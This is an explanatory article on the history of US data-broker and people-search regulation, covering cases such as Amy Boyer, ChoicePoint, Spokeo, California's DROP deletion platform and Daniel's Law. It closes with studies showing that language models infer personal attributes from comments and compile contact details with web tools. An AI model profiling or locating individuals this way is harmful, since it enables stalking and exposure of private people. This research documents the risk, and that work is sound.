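In July 1989 an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her Los Angeles home. He had found her through a private investigator, who got her address from the state's motor vehicle records. Such records were easy to buy. According to figures collected by the FTC, New York sold abstracts for about $5 each, and Rhode Island made $9.7 million from its records.

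Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which took effect in 1997. It bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing a driver's name, address and other personal information except for listed uses. These include government work, insurance, lawsuits, serving court papers, and checking details a customer has given a business. Licensed investigators may obtain the records only for one of the listed uses. The Act originally let states release records more freely if they gave drivers a chance to object. In 1999 Congress required the driver's express consent instead.

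Under the Act, a company that lawfully receives a driving record may resell it only for a permitted use and must keep a list of the buyers for five years. People can sue anyone who knowingly obtains, discloses or uses their records for a forbidden purpose, and a court may award them at least $2,500 without proof of how much they lost. Two federal trial courts struck the Act down in 1997 as an intrusion on the states, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Reno v. Condon* (2000).

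Its weakness is that it covers only one source. The same address may also appear in a deed or a voter file, or come from a lender. A woman in hiding who applies for credit has to give her new address to the lender, which reports it to a credit bureau, and in the 1990s the bureau could sell it to a look-up service.

### P-Trak and the industry's own rules

In June 1996 LEXIS-NEXIS, which sells access to legal and news databases, launched P-Trak. It gave subscribers a person's name, aliases, addresses, month and year of birth, and Social Security number. Banks and other firms used that number to identify callers, so a stranger who had it could impersonate its owner. After about a week of complaints, the company stopped displaying the numbers, though subscribers could still search by them. In September a message about P-Trak spread across the internet, and thousands of people telephoned to protest.

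Much of the data in look-up services came from credit headers, the sections at the top of credit reports that list a person's name, birth date, Social Security number, addresses and telephone number. The Fair Credit Reporting Act did not stop credit bureaus from selling this section separately, and the FTC asked Congress to change that. Three senators asked the agency for a wider study. During that study, fourteen companies, including the three national credit bureaus, agreed on their own rules in the Individual Reference Services Group's *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles* (1997).

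The rules divided customers into three groups, each with a different level of access to non-public information, meaning private information that did not come from public records or sources open to everyone.

| Customer | Access to non-public information |
|---|---|
| Qualified subscribers, such as police forces | Full access, after the service had reviewed the customer and approved the intended use |
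| Professional and commercial users, such as lawyers and banks | Part of the Social Security number, and the month and year of birth |
| General public | No Social Security numbers, birth dates, mothers' maiden names or information about children, and no searches by Social Security number |

An outside reviewer would check each company every year and publish a summary. Suppliers, including the bureaus, promised not to sell to services that broke the rules. The FTC praised this part of the plan because it would put pressure on companies that had not signed.

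The rules placed almost no limits on public records. People could see the non-public information a service held about them, but not the deeds, licences and court files it had combined. The companies argued that they could not alter a public record. The agency replied that companies also introduce errors when they copy a record, let it go out of date or attach it to the wrong person, and that nobody could find such errors without seeing the file.

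The two sides also disagreed about how much harm the services did. The Individual Reference Services Group (1997) wrote in its commentary on the rules that there was no evidence of anyone using the services unlawfully, and that nobody had traced an identity fraud to them. But most services kept no record of who had looked up whom, so even a victim who suspected that a service had been used could rarely prove it. The new rules did not require such records, partly because of the cost and partly because lawyers feared that opponents in a lawsuit could demand to see their searches. The group disbanded in September 2001.

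### Amy Boyer and the broker's duty of care

In 1999 Liam Youens, a New Hampshire man, used a website called Docusearch to find Amy Boyer, who had been his obsession since high school. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (2002) lists what he bought. In late July he paid $20 for her birth date, but Docusearch sent him the birth dates of other Amy Boyers. He then paid $45 for her Social Security number, which the company took from a credit header. He paid $30 for a search by that number, which gave her home address, but he already had it. He paid $109 for her place of work, which Docusearch got through a subcontractor who telephoned Boyer. The subcontractor pretended to be connected with her insurer and to need her work address for a refund, according to *The Amy Boyer Case* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy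 group that filed a brief against Docusearch.

On 15 October Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left and killed himself. He had paid Docusearch $204, not counting a payment it refunded. Under the industry's rules, a member of the public should not have been able to buy a Social Security number or search by one. The FTC had expected the credit bureaus to withhold such data from companies that ignored the rules, yet a credit reporting agency had supplied Boyer's number.

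Boyer's mother sued, and the federal judge asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court to settle several questions of state law. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003), the court said that people generally have no duty to protect others from criminals unless their own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime. It found the risks of stalking and identity theft foreseeable, because stalkers were known to use investigators and thieves to use Social Security numbers. It therefore held that a broker must take reasonable care before disclosing a person's information to a client, especially if the broker does not know the client or why the client wants the information.

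The older privacy claims helped the family less. The court held that selling a Social Security number taken from a credit header could be an "intrusion upon seclusion", the legal wrong of prying into something private, if a jury found it offensive enough. Selling a work address could not support that claim, because anyone can watch a person go to work. The family also could not claim that Docusearch had exploited Boyer's name, because it had sold information about her and had not traded on her reputation. But Docusearch could be liable under the state's consumer-protection law for the deceptive telephone call.

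The duty of care matters for public records because it applies even to information that is not secret. Boyer's work address was not private, but a broker still had to be careful about giving it to a stranger. However, the ruling was binding only in New Hampshire, did not say which checks would be enough, and did not decide that Docusearch had failed to make them. Youens had a website about stalking and killing Boyer, but the company did not know of it, and the federal judge had no evidence on whether a search engine would have found it. The family later settled, so no jury decided whether Docusearch had been careful enough.

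### ChoicePoint sells to thieves

The next scandal also involved a broker that did not know who its customers were. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, one of the largest brokers, announced that criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought people's records. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because California was then the only state that required companies to report breaches. After a public outcry, it notified people elsewhere. The FTC eventually counted more than 163,000 people whose records ChoicePoint had sold to the criminals, and at least 800 cases of identity theft.

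According to the FTC, ChoicePoint had approved applicants who gave a rented mailbox as their business address or sent several companies' applications from the same public fax machine, so nobody had to break into a computer to get the records. Some of the records were consumer reports, so the agency could apply the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires sellers of such reports to check buyers and their purposes. It also accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices under its general consumer-protection powers. In January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the agency's history, and $5 million for victims. It also had to verify its customers, in some cases by visiting them, and accept outside security audits every two years for 20 years.

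Despite the settlement, ChoicePoint left a tool for detecting suspicious searches switched off for four months in 2008, and during that time an intruder looked up thousands of people. It agreed to stricter reporting in 2009. These duties worked because ChoicePoint was an identifiable company with customer accounts and logs that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could examine. They did much less about people-search sites. The FTC found in 2014 that these sites screened customers very little and generally did not check how customers used a profile.

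### Solove's case that aggregation is itself a harm

In the killings and frauds, criminals misused people's profiles. Solove treats aggregation as a separate privacy problem in *The Digital Person* and later in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), one that can exist even if nobody reveals a secret or misuses the result.

Solove argues that people give out facts one at a time and reasonably assume that nobody will combine them to learn something new, such as when Anna Bell's house is empty. He also thinks Franz Kafka's *The Trial* is a better image for most databases than George Orwell's Big Brother, who watches people to control them. Kafka's hero never learns what is in the file that officials use against him. Brokers' profiles give strangers similar power over people, who cannot see or answer the information used to make decisions about them. The profiles are also distorted, because they contain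 only what happened to leave a record. Anna's would include her lawsuit and treatment for anxiety, but little about what she is like as a nurse.

Biographers, reporters and historians also combine facts about people, and few would call that wrong in itself, which is a difficulty for Solove's argument. He accepts that the benefits of aggregation can outweigh its harms, and asks lawmakers to weigh them. That makes his claim easier to defend but harder to turn into a rule, because somebody has to decide which profiles are justified. His argument is strongest against bulk profiling, where a company compiles a file on nearly everyone before anybody has a reason to want one.

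### The two Spokeo cases

Spokeo is a people-search site that combined public records with social media and marketing data. In June 2012 it agreed to pay $800,000 to settle the FTC's claim that it broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The agency alleged that from 2008 to 2010 Spokeo marketed its profiles to recruiters and human resources departments, with advertisements urging them to look beyond the résumé. Marketing the profiles for this purpose made them consumer reports, subject to the Act's rules on buyers and accuracy. Spokeo changed its terms in 2010 to forbid such uses, but according to the FTC it did nothing to make sure existing customers stopped.

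The case showed that the 1970 Act could apply to a website that took much of its material from the open internet. It also showed other sites that they could stay outside the Act by not marketing to employers and by enforcing their own bans.

Thomas Robins, a Virginia man, sued Spokeo over his profile, which described him as married with children, in his fifties, employed, well off and the holder of a graduate degree. He said all of this was wrong and that it hurt his job search, since employers might think him overqualified or unwilling to move. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people claim between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a financial loss.

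In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court considered whether Robins had standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must have an injury that is both "particularized" (it affects him personally) and "concrete" (it is real). The Court decided by six votes to two that the appeals court had considered only the first requirement. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that an intangible harm or a risk of harm can be concrete, but that breaking a procedural rule is not always enough. He gave the example of a wrong postcode, which he thought could hardly hurt anyone. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she thought false information about a job-seeker's education and family was plainly more serious.

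In 2017 the appeals court reconsidered the case and let Robins continue his suit, finding that he had a concrete injury because such details matter to employers. But the Court's test made similar claims harder. A false profile is most likely to count as a concrete injury if someone has seen it and could have acted on it, and the person it describes often can't find out whether anyone has. Solove's harms of exposure and powerlessness fit the test poorly unless a court can compare them to a wrong that judges already recognise, such as defamation.

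### The case for brokers

Brokers can point to many legitimate uses of their services, and the FTC accepted much of this defence. Banks use brokers to confirm that a new customer is not using a stolen identity, and insurers use them to catch false claims. Lawyers use them to find witnesses, heirs and people they must serve with court papers. In 1997 the US Secret Service subscribed to about thirteen look-up services, and health organisations used them to trace bone marrow donors. One child-support group told the FTC that it found 90 percent of the parents it was looking for when it had their Social Security numbers, and 57 percent when it did not.

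Journalists use the same databases to make sure they have the right John Smith, and watchdog groups use them to follow campaign donations. Both uses support open government. A small newspaper gains little from a right to inspect records in 3,000 counties it cannot visit, so a company that gathers the records can make them more public in practice. This is an argument against practical obscurity, which protects corrupt officials along with everyone else.

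Brokers also argue that letting people remove themselves would ruin the product, because those most eager to leave would include debtors, fraudsters and parents avoiding child support. Limiting access to licensed professionals would exclude journalists, and private investigators in states that do not license them.

Not all of these benefits depend on selling profiles to the public. Most of the examples above involve customers such as banks, police forces and law firms, which can identify themselves and explain what they want. People-search products brought in only about an eighth of the nine brokers' revenue from the products the FTC studied in 2014, but they were the ones the agency linked to stalking and to retaliation against police officers and prosecutors. They do help people find old friends and relatives, but a site could ask the person being sought before giving out an address. Brokers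 also have more reason to please their paying customers than to protect the people in their files.

### Is a profile protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the publication of facts, and brokers argue that a profile is a collection of facts. *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) is a strong precedent for them when the facts come from public records. The Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish a television station for accurately reporting a rape victim's name from court documents open to the public.

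*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) extended the argument to commercial data. Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, without the patients' names. Data companies turned the records into reports that drug makers' sales staff used to tailor their pitches to each doctor. A 2007 Vermont law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that Vermont needed a stronger justification than it had because the law singled out one message, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug makers. He rejected privacy as a justification because the law let pharmacies share the same records with almost anyone else. Kennedy added that there was "a strong argument" that the records themselves were speech, but he did not need to decide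 this.

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer called the law ordinary regulation of business. He noted that pharmacies had the records only because the state required them to keep them, and that governments routinely limit what regulated companies do with such information. Among scholars, Jane Bambauer argues in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that the Constitution should protect data because people learn from it, so a law designed to stop them from learning something needs a good reason. Neil Richards replies in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015) that selling a database is mostly commerce. On this reading, Vermont lost because its law discriminated between speakers, and a more even-handed privacy law could survive. Kennedy gave this view some support by suggesting that Vermont might have done better with a broader rule that allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified cases.

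Privacy laws are easier to defend in court when they limit what the government releases. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), the Court rejected a broad challenge to a California law that withheld arrested people's addresses from companies that wanted to use them to sell products or services. It treated the law as a limit on access to the state's own files, not as a ban on speech. The driver-records law similarly sets conditions on the data that state offices release. A law that tells a company to stop publishing an address from a public deed is more open to challenge. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, which lets judges and police officers have their home addresses taken down, later faced such a challenge.

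### The recommendations of 2014

The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress to consider new laws after it studied the nine brokers and found that the choices they offered people were patchy and hard to discover. Four of the five marketing brokers let people opt out, but only two let them correct a mistake. One people-search company required a copy of a driver's licence before it would hide a profile.

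The agency proposed a central website where the largest marketing brokers, perhaps fifty of them, would identify themselves and link to tools that let people see their data and opt out. People-search sites would have to let people see and suppress their own profiles. They would also have to name their sources, so that people could correct errors in the original records, and explain what an opt-out would not cover. Shops and websites would have to tell customers that they shared data with brokers, and get express consent before collecting sensitive information such as health details.

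Commissioner Joshua Wright supported access but doubted that a general right to opt out of marketing would be worth its cost. He also wanted research on whether people would use the central website. By contrast, EPIC's *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014) called the proposals modest and criticized them for not dealing with the profiling and scoring of consumers. Two bills before Congress that year would have made brokers show people their files, but neither passed.

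## 2018–2026: Laws that make brokers register, delete and withhold addresses

When Congress did not act on the Federal Trade Commission's proposals, the states began to regulate data brokers themselves.

### State registries

Vermont passed the first law requiring data brokers to register in 2018. From the following year, brokers had to register with the state annually, pay $100 and disclose whether people could opt out of their databases, but they did not have to offer an opt-out. The law also forbade anyone, including buyers, to acquire brokered data for stalking, harassment or fraud. About 120 companies registered in the first year.

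California created its data broker registry in 2019, and Texas and Oregon passed their registration laws in 2023. In early 2026, these three and Vermont were still the only states that required brokers to register, according to Cloudwards' *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for Residents*.

People can use a registry to find out which companies to write to, but only if those companies have registered. In June 2025 two advocacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the four states' lists and found that 291 companies registered in another state were missing from California's list and 524 were missing from Texas's. Some of these may have had no duty to register, because the states define a broker differently. Few people used the lists anyway. Most brokers on California's 2026 registry had received few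 opt-out requests in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

### California's Delete Act

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a resident reach every registered broker with a single deletion request. It also put the registry under the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy. In early 2026 no other state had a system like it, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*.

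The Act covers only data brokers that also count as a "business" under the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), whose definition excludes many small firms. Registration cost $6,000 in 2026.

A 2025 law also requires registered brokers to disclose whether they have shared data with foreign actors, law enforcement or developers of generative AI systems, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. These disclosures can show that a broker has supplied data to an AI company, but not whether a particular person's record was included.

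### How a deletion request works

The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Suppose Anna Bell, the fictional nurse, lived in California and wanted to use it.

A separate state system first checks that she is a resident and passes only the result to DROP. She then enters details such as her name, email address and phone number. She can also add her phone's advertising ID, her television's ID and her car's identification number, since some brokers file people under their devices and vehicles.

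DROP immediately runs what Anna enters through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that each broker downloads the hashed requests, puts its own data into the same standard format, hashes it and looks for matching strings. A broker that has no data on Anna should therefore learn nothing about her. The protection is weaker for phone numbers, because a dishonest broker could hash every possible number and see which ones were on the list.

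This matching is stricter than the record linkage brokers use to build profiles, where agreement on some fields can outweigh disagreement on another. Hashes must match exactly, and changing one letter of an email address produces a completely different hash. If a broker knows Anna only by an email address she gave up years ago, it will find no match unless she enters that address too. In *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*, the law firm Kelley Drye expects failed matches to be common among brokers that file people under their own advertising identifiers.

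Anna can look up each broker's response with a code that DROP gives her. There are five possible statuses.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Deleted | The broker found a match and deleted everything about her that the law did not let it keep |
| Exempted | The broker found a match but may legally keep the data |
| Opted out of sale | Her details matched several people, so the broker may keep the data but can no longer sell or share it |
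| Not found | The broker has no data on her, or could not match what it has |
| Pending | The broker has not yet processed the request |

Brokers must check DROP at least once every 45 days and then have 45 days to process the requests they find. If Anna files her request just after a broker checks, she may wait about 90 days for an answer. AB 883, signed in September 2026, shortens both periods to 30 days. The change should take effect in January 2027 under the state's usual rule for new laws, according to GovBuddy's *AB 883*.

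Anna has to ask only once. Under the Delete Act, a broker must then delete any new data about her in every cycle, and may not sell it in the meantime. The repeated deletions address people-search companies' earlier objection that deletion was futile because the same facts would come back. To comply, a broker has to keep just enough information to recognise Anna the next time her data arrives.

### The public-information exemption

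The largest gap in the Delete Act comes from its definition of personal information, which it takes from the CCPA. The definition excludes information lawfully available from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media made available to the general public. Most state privacy laws have a public-information exemption like this.

Anna's licence, lawsuit, deed and voter entry come from government records, so a broker could keep them after her request, although other laws may restrict how it uses the voter file. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) gives public-record information as a common example of what brokers may keep. The broker could probably also keep the running club's newsletter if the club had put it on the open web. It would have to delete her warranty card, the phone number it bought from a shop and the advertising categories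 based on her purchases.

There are good reasons for the exemption. Without it, a company that sells title searches might have to delete the name of a home's previous owner, and a fraudster could have his convictions removed from the databases that banks check. The exemption also makes a court less likely to strike the law down, since the First Amendment strongly protects people who repeat facts from public records. But the exemption depends on where each fact came from, regardless of how many facts a broker combines, so one could keep Anna's whole profile if every item in it came from a public record.

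California officials have limited the exemption in one respect. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that an inference about a person can be personal information even if a company drew it from public records. In 2025 CalPrivacy took a similar view in its case against Background Alert, a people-search company that searched public records and inferred who was associated with whom. On this reasoning, a broker might have to delete its prediction that Anna lives alone. It could still sell the deed and the voter entry, and a customer who read both could draw the same conclusion.

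Two other bills on personal data reached the governor in 2026. One expands the CCPA's right to deletion, which covers only data that a business collected from the person making the request. From January 2027 it will also cover data that the business obtained from others, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Legal 500's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026) reported that the governor vetoed the other bill, which would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information outright, and called it "a step too far".

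### Penalties and first results

A broker can be fined $200 a day for failing to register and $200 per request per day for failing to delete data, so one that ignored 10,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $60 million. The penalties CalPrivacy had collected by the summer of 2026 were far smaller and mostly concerned registration. ROR Partners paid $56,600 and Accurate Append $55,400, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, and Background Alert agreed to stop operating through 2028. The law firm Paul, Weiss also reports a $52,400 fine against Cybba.

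CalPrivacy released the first deletion figures on 12 October, announcing that at least one broker had deleted data about 99.9 percent of DROP's users. A typical user's information had been "reported as deleted by more than 150 brokers", out of more than 660 that received the requests, and the number of profiles reported deleted was approaching 100 million. On 24 November the agency reported over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions each, figures also given in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026).

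These numbers come from the brokers, who upload a code for every request after each download. CalPrivacy then counts the codes. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy company's blog, points out that a broker can truthfully report a deletion and still hold exempt records and backup copies. One deletion may remove a single phone number or a complete profile. The first figure, 150, counts brokers for a typical user, while the second, 200, is an average number of deletions, so the increase does not show that brokers deleted more in the six weeks between the two announcements.

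Independent audits of the brokers will not begin until 2028 and will then take place every three years. CalPrivacy published draft audit rules on 13 November 2026. If the rules require auditors to compare a sample of "deleted" codes with what brokers still hold, the audits could show how reliable the totals are.

### Tests of whether opting out works

Researchers and reporters have tested opt-outs and found results worse than the official figures, although most of the tests predate DROP.

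Many brokers made privacy requests difficult. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) audited 250 brokers in California and found that 43 percent made it impossible for people to exercise all their privacy rights, while 64 percent had at least one feature in their process that added substantial friction. They attribute this partly to a system that lets each broker decide how to comply.

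Some brokers also made their deletion pages hard to find. In 2025 the newsrooms The Markup and CalMatters found that 35 of the 499 registered brokers they checked had added code to keep their deletion pages out of search results. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), a guide to DROP, cites this finding. Anyone who knew the URL could still open the page, so the brokers could claim to offer the choice that the law required.

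In 2024, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, signed volunteers up for seven paid services that promise to remove people from people-search sites. It had a few other volunteers send the removal requests themselves, then looked for the volunteers on 13 sites. The paid services removed only 35 percent of the 332 listings within four months. Optery removed 68 percent and EasyOptOuts 65 percent, while the weakest services removed about 6 percent. Volunteers who sent their own requests removed about 70 percent of their listings.

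The test had only a few volunteers for each service, so small differences, such as the three points between Optery and EasyOptOuts, are weak evidence that one service works better than another. The gap between the best and the worst is large enough to show that some customers were paying for very little. Even the most successful approach left nearly a third of the listings online, and a stranger needs only one listing to find a person's address.

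DROP should do better than a paid service because brokers face fines for ignoring it, but it cannot reach sites that never registered or remove the public records that people-search sites rely on. In June 2026, The Markup began a direct test of whether brokers comply by asking Californians for help (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

### Daniel's Law

New Jersey passed a narrower law with far stronger duties. On 19 July 2020 Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had once had a case before the federal judge Esther Salas, went to her New Jersey home dressed as a delivery driver. He shot dead her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, seriously wounded her husband and later killed himself. Salas said afterwards that Den Hollander had compiled a dossier on her family that included their address.

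The state passed Daniel's Law four months later. It protects current and former judges, prosecutors and police officers, along with close relatives who live with them. The legislature later added child-protection investigators. Under one part of the law, protected people can register with a state office, and public agencies must then remove their home addresses from records before releasing them, with some exceptions.

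The other part applies to everyone else. A protected person can send a written notice to any company or individual, and the recipient then has ten business days to stop disclosing the person's home address or unlisted home phone number. Unlike the Delete Act, this part has no general exemption for facts taken from public records. With such an exemption, the law would achieve little, because a homeowner's address is normally in the deed.

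| | California's Delete Act | New Jersey's Daniel's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any resident | Judges, prosecutors, police officers, child-protection investigators and close relatives at home |
| Who must comply | Registered data brokers | Any person or company that receives a notice |
| What it covers | All personal information that is not exempt | Home address and unlisted home phone number |
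| Facts from public records | Exempt | Covered |
| Time limit | 45 days, falling to 30 | 10 business days |
| Who enforces it | Mainly CalPrivacy | The protected person, or someone who has taken over the claim |

In 2023 the legislature made it much easier to sue. Courts must now award at least $1,000 for each violation, even if the plaintiff cannot show a loss, and may add punitive damages if the company acted willfully or recklessly. Protected people can also assign their claims to someone else to pursue.

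Congress passed a federal version, the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, in December 2022. It bars data brokers from selling federal judges' home addresses and similar details, and gives websites 72 hours to take them down after a written request.

### The Atlas lawsuits

A New Jersey company called Atlas Data Privacy used the 2023 changes to sue more than 100 companies, including people-search sites, marketing firms and property websites. Around the start of 2024, it helped thousands of police officers and other protected people send notices. It began suing in February, using claims that about 19,000 of those people had assigned to it. A company that had ignored notices from all 19,000 people would owe at least $19 million.

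The companies complained that Atlas had sent huge batches of notices to create lawsuits, and that a business cannot easily check thousands of names in ten days. Atlas could answer that the sums were large because so many protected people were in the databases. It could also cite their reasons for wanting to be removed, such as the threats against their family that one police couple in the suits described after their address had spread online.

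The defendants mainly argued that the law violates the First Amendment. In November 2024 Harvey Bartle, the federal judge hearing many of the cases, refused to dismiss them. He upheld the law, but only after interpreting it to require at least negligence for liability, so a company that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay. The companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey.

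The case then depended on whether, under state law, a company can be liable without having been careless. On 12 August 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that Daniel's Law does not require any particular mental state. A company that receives a valid notice and still discloses the address after ten business days is liable, even if it was trying to comply.

The ruling makes the suits easier to win, but it also makes the law harder to defend against a constitutional challenge. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court set aside a judgment against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. One of its reasons was that the newspaper was liable regardless of its state of mind. Supporters of Daniel's Law can reply that the newspaper had no warning, whereas a broker has a written notice and time to act on it. But a broker that has received notice may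 still miss a record by accident because its files spell the officer's name differently, a long-standing problem in record linkage. The constitutional question is now pending before the Third Circuit.

The New Jersey Supreme Court had already rejected a challenge to Daniel's Law from a more sympathetic opponent, the local journalist Charles Kratovil. He discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours away in Cape May, and he lawfully obtained the exact address through a records request to an election office. The director sent him a notice under Daniel's Law, and Kratovil sued. In June 2025 the court ruled unanimously that Kratovil could report that the director lived in Cape May but could be stopped from publishing the street and house number. It reasoned that the state had a very strong interest in officials' safety and that the story did not need the exact address.

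That distinction works well for this story because readers only needed to know how far away the director lived. It would work less well for a report that an official had undervalued a particular house for tax purposes. Other courts may disagree with it. In 2025 a federal judge struck down West Virginia's version of the law under the First Amendment.

Another objection is that the law protects only certain professions. A nurse with a violent former partner may be in as much danger as a judge, but she cannot send a notice. Extending the right to everyone would be fairer, but it would make exceptions for journalism, property sales and court business much more important. New Jersey avoided most of this problem by keeping the group small.

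### The Minnesota shootings

On 14 June 2025 a man disguised as a police officer went to the homes of two Minnesota legislators. He shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, then killed State Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband, Mark. Prosecutors charged Vance Boelter with the attacks.

According to an FBI affidavit, investigators found notebooks in which Boelter had listed dozens of officials, many with their home addresses, and 11 people-search services. *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts the number of state and federal officials at more than 45 and describes the addresses as coming from data brokers through people-search sites.

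The notebooks are strong evidence that the attacker knew about people-search sites and planned to use them, but they do not show that he needed them to find every victim. News reports at the time noted that Hoffman's address was on his official legislative page and Hortman's was on her campaign website, so removing the addresses from people-search sites would not have hidden them. But these sites let someone collect dozens of addresses in the same way, without checking which officials have published theirs.

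California's legislature responded by rewriting AB 883, a 2025 bill that originally covered what public agencies share. Mahoney (2026) told CalPrivacy's board in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* that the version before the legislature in early 2026 would have given elected officials and judges a faster way to have brokers delete their data. The final law does much less. From July 2027, state and local offices must tell officials and judges that they can use DROP. If a broker breaks the rules, the attorney general, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue on behalf of the affected officials and judges to recover their actual losses, and a court can add punitive damages for willful violations.

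The officials' requests will go through the same platform as everyone else's, with the same timetable and exemptions, so a broker can refuse to delete an official's address if it comes from a deed. Daniel's Law does cover addresses taken from deeds, which has led to years of constitutional litigation.

### The failed federal rule

The broadest recent federal attempt to regulate brokers relied on an old law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under that Act, proposed to treat many more brokers as consumer reporting agencies.

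The proposal would generally have treated selling information about a person's credit history, credit score, debts or income as selling a consumer report, whatever the buyer intended to do with it. Companies selling this information would have had to follow the Act's rules on buyers, accuracy and disputes. Brokers could no longer have avoided the Act by telling customers not to use the data for decisions about credit or jobs.

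The proposal also covered credit headers, the source of the Social Security number that Docusearch sold to Amy Boyer's killer. The rule would have stopped credit bureaus from selling these headers to anyone without a permitted purpose, so people-search sites could have lost one of their best sources. It would have done less about addresses that brokers copied from deeds and other public records, and the sites could still have used those to find most homeowners.

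Brokers and banks objected that fraud checks rely on credit headers, and that the CFPB was stretching a 1970 statute beyond its text. The first objection is serious, because a bank may need to check a new customer's address before it has any credit transaction to justify a report. The second gained support when the CFPB's leadership changed. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying the rule was no longer necessary or appropriate and did not fit its current reading of the Act.

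In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The law does not restrict sales to buyers in the United States, such as someone who wants a neighbour's address.

After the Minnesota shootings, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Protecting Americans from Doxing and Political Violence Act, which would give everyone the kind of protection that federal judges have. In 2025 he asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which any one senator can prevent, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. Cruz argued that the bill could make it harder for parents to learn whether a sexual predator lived nearby. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. A federal privacy law could also override stricter state rules, and CalPrivacy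 has lobbied against bills that would override California's.

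## 2023–2025: Language models that infer, search and compile

Registries, deletion requests and takedown notices mainly affect companies that already hold files on people. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers showed that language models could do much of a data broker's work without such a file. One team had models infer personal facts from online comments. Another had models with web access collect contact details, and a third built a group of agents that read a person's posts and wrote a profile.

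### Inferring facts from comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment does not mention a city, but hook turns are a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, identified the city as Melbourne.

To find out how often this works, the researchers took 520 random profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where people usually post under invented names. They spent about 112 hours reading the 5,814 comments in these profiles and noting each person's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status wherever they could. They kept the 1,066 facts they were fairly sure of. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same information.

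GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses did so 95.2 percent of the time. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family got 51 percent and the largest 66 percent. The researchers estimated that using a model cost a hundredth as much as human labelling and was 240 times as fast.

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right, so these percentages measure agreement with careful human readers. The test also left out facts the readers could not infer, and it covered only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight for each of 520 people).

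Removing obvious clues gave limited protection. After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that masked names, places, organisations, dates and numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86 to 55 percent, even though the tool was meant to remove every mention of a place. Masking worked best on facts that people had stated outright and much less well on clues in local slang or daily habits.

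### Collecting contact details from the web

The models in that test had only the comments that researchers gave them. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting models look things up. They asked three models that were current in July 2024 for the names and contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities, giving them only the university's name. They tested each model in three setups: without the web, with a search tool that returned short excerpts, and with tools that could also open pages and follow links.

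Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task every time. The other two models did best when they could open pages.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

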